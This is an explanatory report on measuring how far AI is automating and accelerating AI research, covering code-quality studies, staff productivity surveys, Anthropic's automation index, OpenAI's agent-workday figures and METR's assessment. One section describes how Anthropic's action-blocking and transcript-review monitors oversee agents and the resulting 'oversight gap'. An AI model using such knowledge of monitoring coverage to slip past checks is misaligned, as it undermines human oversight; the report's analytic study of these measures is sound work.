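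Human attention is harder to expand than AI output. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, the agents employees were directly working with put in six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even staff in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many employees now spend time monitoring agents and building tools to keep track of them, which Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work". Engineers didn't have this work when they typed the code themselves.

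### The quality of the code

Fixing AI-written code later also uses up some of the time it saved. Anthropic judges code by whether it works and whether another engineer can understand it and build on it. On whether it works, the company says that for a year its staff have had to correct, redirect or take over from Claude less and less often, even on the hardest tasks.

Claude took longer to meet the second standard. Many staff thought its code had only caught up with their colleagues' by about the middle of 2026, and the company expected it to be better within the year. These opinions come from people who build and sell Claude, but Anthropic had little reason to falsely admit that the code was worse in late 2025. That admission suggests that the first surge of AI-written code was below the company's usual standard.

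The best measurement comes from public projects. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected 302,579 commits labelled with one of five AI coding tools, from 6,299 fairly popular GitHub projects. They used automated scanners to look for likely faults in the files just before and just after each commit. They attributed a fault to the commit if it appeared only afterwards, on a line the commit had changed, and then checked whether it was still in the latest version of the project.

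At least one new fault appeared in 9.1 percent of the commits. The rate ranged from 7.5 percent for GitHub Copilot to 14.8 percent for Google's Gemini, with Claude at 11.5 percent. There were 484,366 faults in all, an average of more than 17 per faulty commit, so the faults were concentrated in a fairly small share of the commits.

Most of the faults were minor. About 89 percent were "code smells", such as an unused variable, which make code harder to maintain but don't usually break it. Another 6 percent were errors that could make a program fail, and about 5 percent were security risks. In one case, an agent called Devin used a variable it had never defined, and a maintainer fixed the mistake 42 days later.

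The AI tools' commits also removed 439,817 code smells from old code while adding 432,748 new ones, a slight improvement overall. They did worse on serious problems, adding more errors than they fixed and about one and a half times as many security risks as they removed. Liu and colleagues found that 22.7 percent of the AI-introduced faults they could track were still in the latest version of the code.

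The study has no human baseline. People also leave unused variables and forget to define things, so we can't tell whether a fault rate of 9.1 percent is better or worse than theirs. Liu and colleagues deliberately left out the comparison because many commits without a label also contain AI-written code. The scanning programs also make mistakes. When two of the researchers checked 99 of the reported faults by hand, about 86 percent were real. The data end in March 2026, so they are weak evidence about later models.

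The results show that AI-written code creates continuing cleanup work. Liu and colleagues also cite research on 807 projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor. It found a temporary increase in speed but a lasting increase in code complexity. If complex code slows later work, measuring only the first few weeks will make AI look more helpful than it is.

### Estimates of the speed-up

METR's controlled trials, in which chance determines whether a developer may use AI on each task, have found much smaller gains than developers tend to report. In the first trial, from early 2025, experienced developers working on familiar code were about 20 percent slower with AI, even though they believed it had made them faster. In early results from the second, published in February 2026, returning developers finished tasks about 18 percent sooner with AI and new recruits about 4 percent sooner, though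 neither result ruled out a small slowdown. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many developers had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), by a METR researcher, estimates the gain without a control group. It divides the estimated time a task would take without AI by the time the person spent on it, as judged from the messages they typed. This measures the gain only on work that people chose to give an agent.

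Patel raised the result of the first trial with Amodei in their February interview. He asked how AI companies could be getting such large gains when the same few companies kept taking the lead from one another. He suggested that if the best coding model helped its maker so much, that company should take a lasting lead.

Amodei said that the gains within Anthropic were "really just unambiguous" and that commercial pressure left no time for tools that only made people feel productive. But he estimated that coding models were providing a modest gain of "maybe, I don't know, a 15-20% total factor speed up", compared with perhaps 5 percent six months earlier. He said that a 5 percent gain was too small to notice and that AI was only now becoming one of several things that affected who was ahead.

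He didn't explain what "total factor" meant. Economists use "total factor productivity" to mean output relative to all inputs combined, so he may have been talking about Anthropic's overall progress, which also depends on how much computing power it has. If so, the gain for each engineer could be considerably larger than 15 to 20 percent. The figure is still striking, because he had just said that AI was writing 90 percent of the code at his company.

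Anthropic's research staff gave a far higher figure the next month. The company asked 130 of them how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time, compared with no AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. According to Anthropic, the question covered the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude much of the extra work people take on only because AI makes it easy.

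Under Amdahl's law, AI can make someone's whole job four times faster only if the parts it doesn't help with took up at most a quarter of the original time. That limit assumes AI makes everything else instant. If AI makes the rest ten times faster, the limit falls to about a sixth. A researcher who spends nearly all day running experiments might meet it, but that seems a lot to expect of the median employee.

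The staff also had to guess how long their work would have taken without AI, which is hard for engineers who haven't written code by hand for months. Anthropic accepts that many of them may not have thought carefully about the question, and it cites METR's research on developers who overestimate their gains. The company expects the true figure was "somewhat lower" than four, but it finds the general claim plausible and says many of its technical staff do their core work several times faster.

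### Greenblatt's case against the fourfold figure

Greenblatt objected to the figure in April, after Anthropic reported it in the system card for Mythos Preview. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he complained that Anthropic hadn't made clear what it meant by productivity or how much it believed the figure.

Greenblatt thought the most useful definition of speed-up was what he calls serial labour acceleration. By this definition, AI gives Anthropic a fourfold acceleration if the company would be equally happy to have no AI but employees who could each do four hours of work in every hour. That work includes meetings and thinking as well as coding. Greenblatt thought a fourfold acceleration was very unlikely. He estimated about 1.55 times for all work and 1.75 times for research engineering alone, though he had little confidence in these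 figures. He also believed that well-informed Anthropic employees who had thought about the question would put the acceleration closer to 1.5 than to 4.

Other meanings of "four times as productive" are much less impressive. An employee might mean that this week's tasks would have taken four weeks without AI, which could be true even if many of them weren't worth the time they would have taken. Or the employee might mean that AI is as useful as quadrupling the staff. Greenblatt thinks that is worth much less than making the existing staff four times faster, presumably because large teams spend more time coordinating. He also doubts that anyone can convert the share of AI-written lines into a figure for the speed-up.

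The meaning given to "speed-up" affects how soon Greenblatt expects AI to take over AI research. If he came to believe in a true fourfold acceleration, he would cut his median estimate of the time until AI can fully automate coding from four years to about 1.3. He would do so mostly because he would realise that present models were more capable than he had thought.

He then estimated how much faster AI itself would improve. Researchers need computing power to run their experiments, so making them four times faster without giving them more of it doesn't produce four times the progress. Greenblatt uses this rough formula for research progress:

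R = L^0.55 × C^0.45

Here L is how many times faster people work, C is how many times more computing power they have for experiments, and R is how many times faster research goes. With L at 4 and C unchanged at 1, R is about 2.15. But he attributes only two-thirds of AI progress to research. The other third comes from using more computing power to train each model, which faster staff don't affect:

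Overall progress = (2/3 × 2.15) + 1/3 ≈ 1.75

A fourfold acceleration of labour would therefore make AI progress about 1.75 times faster. Greenblatt isn't sure of the exponents, and thinks the one for labour could plausibly be as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.7. At those extremes, AI progress would be about 1.3 or 2.1 times faster.

By the same formula, Greenblatt's own estimate of 1.55 gives progress that is about 18 percent faster. This is in the middle of Amodei's range of 15 to 20 percent, if Amodei was talking about overall progress. The agreement may be partly luck, since Greenblatt was considering a newer and stronger model. But Amodei's remark fits Greenblatt's estimate much better than the staff survey. For the remark and the survey both to be right under this formula, Anthropic's speed-up would have had to jump from at most 20 percent to about 75 percent in roughly a month.

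Anthropic used a very different conversion. One danger it watches for is AI doubling the pace of AI progress. In the system card, it estimated that this would take an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe", or about fortyfold. Greenblatt thought a little over fivefold would be enough, and said a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would put the requirement at around eightfold.

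| Estimate | Labour speed-up needed to double AI progress |
|---|---|
| Greenblatt | About 5 times |
| AI Futures Project model, according to Greenblatt | About 8 times |
| Anthropic | About 40 times |

A disagreement about exponents can't explain a gap this large. Even with the labour exponent at 0.3, the lowest value Greenblatt finds plausible, a fortyfold acceleration would more than double the pace of progress. He suggested two explanations. Anthropic might have its own model of how AI speeds up research, in which case it should publish the model or let outsiders review it. Or the survey might mostly capture how people feel about AI, so a "4" would correspond to a much smaller real acceleration.

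The second explanation seems more likely, given Anthropic's later caution about the survey and Amodei's low figure in February. But it would make the survey a poor warning, because nobody would know which answer should worry them. Greenblatt wanted Anthropic to publish the exact question and say how long people had spent answering it. He thought that, ideally, an independent group would question staff who understood the different meanings of uplift. METR did a broader assessment of Anthropic that autumn.

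### The case for the extra code

A reader commenting under the Redwood Research post objected to two of the measures Greenblatt discussed: how long the present tasks would have taken without AI, and what share of the work AI does. The reader said both ignore how AI changes the work a company does, and thought serial labour acceleration was better in this respect but still not ideal. Even employees who could work several times faster would not write as much code by hand as people now produce with AI, because it would still take too long, so they would do other things instead. A figure based on last year's kinds of projects therefore leaves out any value in the new ones.

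Some of the new work is clearly valuable. The 800 fixes that Claude made to Anthropic's API in April would have taken an engineer four years, so no sensible manager would have assigned them, but they made the service more reliable for customers.

In August, the company turned to complaints that claude.ai was slow. *How we made claude.ai 3x faster in two weeks* (Wang, Attard and G., 2026) describes how a team working with Claude made 3,000 changes in two weeks. The team measured the four actions that make up 95 percent of what users do. For three of them, the paper gives the waiting time that 75 percent of users stayed within.

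| Action | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Opening claude.ai and being able to type | 3.1 seconds | 0.55 seconds |
| Starting a Claude Code session | 0.8 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| Loading a cloud session in Claude Cowork | 2.6 seconds | 0.73 seconds |

This is better evidence than a count of lines, because users can notice a page that opens in half a second. But making pages open faster is also close to an ideal job for AI, because a computer can time every attempt. Claude could try thousands of small changes and keep the ones that worked. Wang and colleagues write that "Once Claude can measure something, it can make it faster," but much of an engineer's work has no such measure.

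Wilmers and colleagues followed the same Anthropic employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Across the company, code per person, sales per salesperson and the number of contracts processed all rose. Sales and contracts are closer to what a business wants than lines of code are. But demand for Anthropic's products was growing extremely fast at the same time, which would have raised both even without AI. People may also take up new tools just when they have more work to do.

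Greenblatt's estimate of 1.55 is consistent with all of this. A company whose staff get about 50% more done is much more productive, and some of that gain could well come from jobs that weren't worth doing before. But the extra code would have to be worth far more than these examples suggest to bring the gain close to fourfold.

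## How companies and METR began to measure research automation directly

Counting code leaves out much of what AI researchers do, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. In March, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) listed more than a dozen other things that AI companies could track. By November, Anthropic and OpenAI had both published figures on how much research work AI was doing, and METR had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic trying to find out how much faster the company's models were improving.

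### The case for measuring research itself

Chan and colleagues thought the existing evidence was poor because most of it came from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. Benchmarks mainly test software engineering rather than the ability to come up with research ideas or choose between them, and a model that does well on them may be less useful in a real workplace. There was even less evidence about the consequences, including whether AI was helping safety researchers as much as their colleagues and how often its mistakes got past the people checking them.

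Chan and colleagues suggest tracking how many researchers a company employs, how they spend their time, and how much of the company's research budget goes to capital, such as computers, rather than people. They also propose measures of control, such as how often companies use AI in high-stakes decisions and what its permissions allow it to do. Any of these measures could mislead on its own. For example, a company might cut its research staff because it was short of money. They therefore recommend combining the measures, and say it could be a serious concern if AI took a larger part in high-stakes decisions while people were finding more defects in its work.

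Some of these figures, such as the number of researchers, are ones a company already has and would be easy to collect, but a controlled trial of research with and without AI takes far more effort. Companies may regard the numbers as trade secrets, so the paper suggests sharing the sensitive ones only with auditors or key government officials.

Staff surveys are also easy to run, but they had not worked well. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticised the sample size, the lack of detail in the questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. METR's own survey of technical workers, published the same month, shows how much the wording matters. The median respondent said AI had made them three times as fast but had raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times (METR,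 2026).

In a July note for METR, Kwa (2026) used Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code to estimate how much more its researchers were getting done overall. The gain from coding agents came out above twofold in every economic model in the note. But Kwa assumed that each new line was as good and as concise as the lines people wrote before 2025, and Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure overstates the gain. Others at METR disagreed with the note.

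A company needs a list of what research involves before it can measure research directly. The research group Epoch AI has published one, inspired by O*NET, a long-standing system for classifying jobs. Epoch AI's list divides the work of building frontier AI into six phases, which OpenAI names in its September account.

| Phase | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Deciding | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources |
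| Designing | Research ideas and engineering plans |
| Building | Code and datasets |
| Running | Training and test runs, hardware, serving models to users |
| Analysing | Experiments, models, how people use them, other groups' work |
| Communicating | Findings, feedback, progress and decisions |

A count of merged code mostly measures the building phase. It also captures some of the running and analysing, because both need programs, but almost none of the deciding.

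### Anthropic's automation index

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude was doing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents it with two other measurements, one of how well people and monitoring systems oversee AI agents and one of how the company divides its computing power. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the company built the index:

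1. Anthropic sampled internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and drew up a list of about 15,000 tasks involved in developing its models.
2. It sorted them into 542 nodes, some broad and some narrow. The narrowest level has 378 kinds of task, or about 40 of the original tasks for each kind.
3. Claude investigated how staff carried out these tasks and what part AI played.
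4. A separate Claude model read the evidence and gave each kind of task an automation level.

The levels come from Epoch AI and are similar to the ratings for self-driving cars. At AL0, people do the task without AI. At the middle levels, AI first assists and then collaborates. At AL4, it leads, doing most of the task from a general instruction while a person only supervises. At AL5, it works without human involvement.

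In August 2026, Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI R&D work, up from less than 1 percent in February. Its involvement was at the "collaborates" level or higher in more than 90 percent of the work, so it collaborated with people without taking the lead in at least 64 percent. None of the work was fully autonomous. The 26 percent figure made headlines, as in Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) for the technology site Engadget.

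The index counts work that has crossed the line from "collaborates" to "leads", so its rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent doesn't mean that Claude was doing 26 times as much. Suppose an engineer had to correct an agent's repairs to failed training runs twice a day in February, but only had to approve them in August. That task would move from "collaborates" to "leads", although the AI had already been doing most of it. If many tasks were just below the line in February, a fairly modest improvement in the models could move a lot of them over it within months.

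This also makes it risky to extend the trend. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. This could happen, but the forecast assumes that the remaining tasks will follow at a similar pace, and the first ones were presumably the easiest to hand over.

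### Claude as its own judge

Claude both collected the evidence for the index and rated its own part in the work. Using a separate model as the judge should catch some mistakes, such as the first model misreading a document. It won't reliably catch mistakes that both models tend to make, and two versions of Claude probably share many of those.

The records may also mislead both models. Agents log everything they do at length, while a researcher may settle on the important idea during a walk and write down one line about it. A judge working from documents would then give the AI too much credit. It could also give the AI too little credit if someone got the idea from Claude and didn't mention this in the notes.

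The obvious way to check the judge's ratings is to compare them with those of the people who did the work. Even close agreement would leave some doubt, because staff at AI companies have often overestimated how much the tools help them. It would be better if outsiders watched a sample of the tasks and rated them without seeing Claude's answer. This might become possible, because Anthropic says it will embed evaluators from several independent organisations, with about the same access as its internal risk teams, and have them monitor figures like these.

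Anthropic's incentives are mixed, so there is no strong reason to think it wanted a high figure. A high figure helps promote Claude and supports Amodei's argument that AI companies should slow down together, but it also makes regulation more likely and brings the company closer to the limits in its own safety rules.

Anthropic examined more than a billion decisions its agents made in August and found that a system that checks actions before they happen had blocked about one in 47,000. Another system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of those go to a person. So when Claude "leads" a task, other software does nearly all of the routine monitoring. Chan and colleagues use the term "oversight gap" for the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Anthropic's figures describe how much checking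 takes place but can't show how much bad behaviour the checks miss.

### OpenAI's agent-workdays

OpenAI had published its own figures eleven days before Anthropic did. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the time people worked.

eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that an agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, so the agents ran for 24.8 hours for every eight that a person worked. The count includes agents working in parallel and the subagents they start. It measures only time, so an hour spent on the wrong approach counts as much as an hour spent solving the problem. Wilmers and colleagues had found about six hours of agent work per employee hour at Anthropic that August, but they looked at all employees rather than just researchers,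 so the two companies' figures aren't directly comparable.

Use of the agents was very uneven. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown a lot over the same period, which would have allowed more experiments even without better agents.

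OpenAI then sorted the agents' output by Epoch AI's phases. In January, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring experiments. High-level planning was still a minimal part of the output.

This last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI measured output in tokens, the small pieces of text a model produces. A program can take many thousands of tokens, but "stop this project and move the computers to the other one" takes about a dozen. Planning would therefore be a small part of the output even if agents made all the decisions. Better evidence is OpenAI's statement that people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

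Researchers also asked one another for help less often. Attendance fell during 2026 at several teams' regular sessions for colleagues with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal help channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where the questions went instead. Better documentation might explain some of the decline, but it is still useful evidence because it reflects what people did rather than their guesses about their own productivity.

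OpenAI also estimated how often agents succeeded, using another AI agent to classify the sessions. Success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once. The company excluded tasks with unclear outcomes, which may well be the ones that take the most skill to judge.

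OpenAI says these results meet its goal of building an "automated research intern" by September. It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition allows for substantial human intervention. OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

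Both companies had measured the work that goes into research. METR wanted to know whether that work was producing more capable models any faster. On 5 November it published its assessment of Anthropic, the most detailed by any outsider.

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on its report on Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal records on staffing, computing power and the use of AI. According to a passage from the report that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic also gave them data on each main stage of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and its own forecasts and analyses of the speed-up. The team didn't try out the unreleased models and hadn't asked to.

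Anthropic did not pay METR but supplied free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. One team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR decided on its own methods and conclusions. Anthropic could refuse requests for data, and midway through the project it dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and other work.

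METR's main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = points gained per month since October 2025 / points gained per month from March 2024 to October 2025

The result was 1.9. If Anthropic's scores had been rising by one point a month, they would now be rising by 1.9. They would gain about 23 points in twelve months, which would have taken about 23 months at the old rate.

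The scores of several newer, unreleased models also lie on the steeper line, which makes a lasting change more likely than a single jump. Mowshowitz explains that someone looking only at the models Anthropic has released could argue that progress jumped once with Mythos and otherwise continued at the old pace. Anthropic's earlier estimate, which included the released models but not the unreleased ones, was about 1.7.

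### How uncertain the doubling is

METR gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the acceleration. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models to include. The result also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed. Other assumptions gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well.

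The acceleration may also be overstated if Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before late 2025, the period used for comparison. In the example above, an old rate of 1.3 points a month instead of one would cut the acceleration from 1.9 to about 1.5. When METR included models from every developer, it found an acceleration of only 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does. Under the first explanation, some of the apparent acceleration isn't real.

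Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they said that 1.3 or 3 times the old rate wouldn't surprise them. They relied partly on evidence other than AECI, most of which they couldn't publish.

AP (2026) summarized the finding by saying Anthropic was "developing its artificial intelligence systems around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. This summary is fair, but readers could take it to mean that a new model takes half as long to build. METR measured how fast scores rise, mostly on tasks with clear answers. It is uncertain how far the gains extend to messier work, and the benchmarks are becoming less informative as the models approach the maximum score.

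### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. This figure is unrelated to the 80 percent of merged code. If the pace of progress has gone from 1 to 2, AI would be responsible for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without it would be about 1.2.

Anthropic could have sped up for reasons other than research automation. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures across the field and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new technique like this can speed up progress even if people do all the research. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause at Anthropic, but thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025.

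The staff METR interviewed didn't agree about the cause either. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR found that AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". Most of AI's effect so far therefore seems to have come from helping people.

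A doubling of progress would require a much larger speed-up of the researchers. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates how much larger in a personal post, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Like Greenblatt, Cotra treats training compute as a separate source of progress. If better methods used to supply between half and two-thirds of the progress and compute keeps growing at the same rate, methods must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before for overall progress to double. Cotra widens this range to between two and three because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.

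If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better methods, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as people use up the easy ones, so Cotra's final guess is about ten times. This is a speed-up in everything researchers do, like Greenblatt's serial labour acceleration.

The formula Greenblatt proposed in April gives lower numbers. The table shows the results for the range METR considers plausible, with 80 percent of the increase attributed to AI.

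| Pace of progress compared with before | Pace with only AI's part of the increase | Labour speed-up by Greenblatt's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.24 times | about 1.7 times |
| 2 times | 1.8 times | about 4.2 times |
| 3 times | 2.6 times | about 9.3 times |

METR's central estimate therefore implies a speed-up of about fourfold in October. Anthropic's staff had given the same figure in March, and Greenblatt had rejected it at the time as far too high. He could have been right in April, since the models improved a good deal over the summer. But according to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected progress to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast over the year as a whole, well below METR's result.

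By October, Anthropic's staff were giving much higher estimates, averaging about a twelvefold speedup from the best internal model in informal emoji polls on Slack. Cotra notes that this is close to the estimate of ten. The match shouldn't be given much weight, since Cotra calls that estimate very uncertain and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The lower estimate of about four seems safer, though it also depends on METR being right about the doubling.

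### Redactions and Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions removed important intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods were improving, and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could disclose where a redaction affected its conclusions, but not what had been redacted. Even the full evidence was inconclusive, because much of it had several plausible interpretations.

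Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions as a way to avoid helping competitors. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said many of its conclusions matched his own. His argument is reasonable for details of training methods. It is less convincing for a summary of the bottlenecks, because the public has to take one of the assessment's most worrying findings on trust. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

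The exact size of the acceleration matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for it. According to Cotra, Anthropic crosses the threshold when its models improve at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI automation could plausibly explain the difference. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic judged that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not doubled its speed. According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less definite in the private version. Its central estimate was a speedup of just below a factor of two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it said it might plausibly have passed two already.

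METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", which is surely right. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but METR thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

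Cotra thinks Anthropic has now crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration, while Anthropic says only that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. The published evidence can't settle this, since METR's range for the speedup runs from well below twofold to well above it. The baselines also differ. Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI was contributing much, whereas METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic's progress was slow in that period, the company could now be moving at twice that average rate without having reached the threshold.

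### Why 80 percent, 26 percent and "twice as fast" differ

| Figure | Date | What it measures | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 80% | May 2026 | Merged lines of code attributed to Claude | Anthropic |
| About 26% | August 2026 | Research and development work that Claude leads while a person supervises | Anthropic, with Claude as judge |
| About 2 times | October 2026 | How fast Anthropic's models improve on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | METR |

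All three could be accurate at once. For example, a hypothetical research project took 20 working days before AI. AI now writes all of the code and manages the experiments, but the experiments take as long to run as before because the computers are no faster.

| Phase | Days before AI | Days with AI | Who leads now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding | 1 | 1 | Person |
| Designing | 2 | 2 | Person |
| Building | 8 | 1 | AI |
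| Running | 5 | 5 | AI |
| Analysing | 3 | 2 | Person |
| Communicating | 1 | 1 | Person |
| Total | 20 | 12 | |

AI wrote 100 percent of the code in this project but led only two of the six phases, or 33 percent. If the phases are weighted by how long they used to take, AI led 65 percent of the work. The project finished 1.67 times as fast. None of these numbers measures how much better the next model will be, because the experiment may have shown that the idea being tested doesn't work.

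The shares of code and of work led by AI can't exceed 100 percent, but the pace of progress has no upper limit. METR's measure also responds later than the others. METR (2026) explained in a July note on measuring automation that an acceleration in capabilities becomes visible only once a model has them. Anthropic can count the code its engineers merged this week, but the experiments that code makes possible may not affect a finished model for months. Much of the research behind the models in METR's data must have taken place before August, at a time when Claude led less of the work. If the agents leading 26 percent of the work in August were speeding up research, part of the effect would show up only in models that Anthropic finished after METR had left.

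## What counting code leaves out: research judgement and alignment research

Much of the research work that a line count leaves out depends on what researchers call judgement or taste: choosing a problem, picking experiments that might help solve it, and telling a real result from a fluke. A team without good judgement can run ten times as many experiments and learn little more.

AI models were already very good at reaching a goal that someone else had set. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that the size of these gains depends on how slow the starting code is, so they don't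 carry over to real training. The test also requires no judgement about what to aim for, because timing the code shows whether each attempt worked.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic also used its own records to test its models' research judgement. It took Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers were investigating open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments in these sessions when the researcher went in an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. Various Claude models were given only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which was also given the outcome of the session, then judged whether the model's choice or the researcher's was better.

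Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51 percent of the time. Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. Each percentage is based on 129 moments and has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when its researchers chose badly, so neither result means that Claude had better judgement than they did. The company also ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and there the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time.

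The two sets of moments allow a rough estimate of how Claude would do overall. If q is the fraction of moments at which researchers go astray, then:

Claude's overall win rate = 0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

Researchers would have to go wrong at about 68 percent of moments for Claude to win half the time. If they went wrong at a quarter of moments, Claude would win 31 percent of the time. These estimates are rough because many real decisions are neither clearly good nor clearly bad, and the 20 percent figure describes the models in general rather than Mythos Preview alone.

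Hindsight probably affected both results. The judge had the outcome of the researcher's choice but had to estimate the outcome of Claude's suggestion, which nobody had tried. That would tend to raise Claude's win rate where the researcher had failed and lower it where the researcher had succeeded, so the true rates may be closer together than 64 and 20 percent.

### Designing experiments

A test can avoid this problem by running the experiments that a model proposes. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) did this with eight unpublished research tasks, including choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. To separate judgement from coding ability, it had the model being tested only describe each experiment in words and read a report of the results. A coding agent running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the programming for every model tested.

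Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful AI chip, and last up to 120 hours in total. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, many of whom had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two attempted each task, with the same coding agent and the same limits, but without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting them. The best human attempt at each task became the standard for the models:

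compute multiplier = chip time the best expert needed / chip time the model needed to reach the same score

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an average multiplier of 2.3, so it could match the best expert's 40-hour score in about 17 hours of computing. Its attempts cost $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, including pay.

The 95 percent confidence interval for the multiplier is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results varied greatly from task to task. Opus 5.5 was probably more efficient than the experts on these tasks, but its lead may have been small. Claude Fable 5.1 scored about 1.7, but its interval is wide enough that the model may have been no better than the experts.

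The multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of the models' final solutions, measured against the experts', has doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. Models' speed at finding good solutions has improved much faster than their ability to find excellent ones.

The tasks were also tidier than most research. A model could quickly and reliably find out how well each attempt had scored, which researchers often can't do. When Jaffe and Sherburn ran a variation on four of the tasks without telling the models how they would be scored, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop, and the comparison was harsh on the model because the experts could see their scores, but the result is still a reason not to assume that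 2.3 would apply to messier work. TasteVal also gave the models their problems, so it didn't test whether they could find one worth solving.

### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI set a harder task the same month. It asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new technique for improving a language model after its initial training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their techniques with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method developed by human researchers in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

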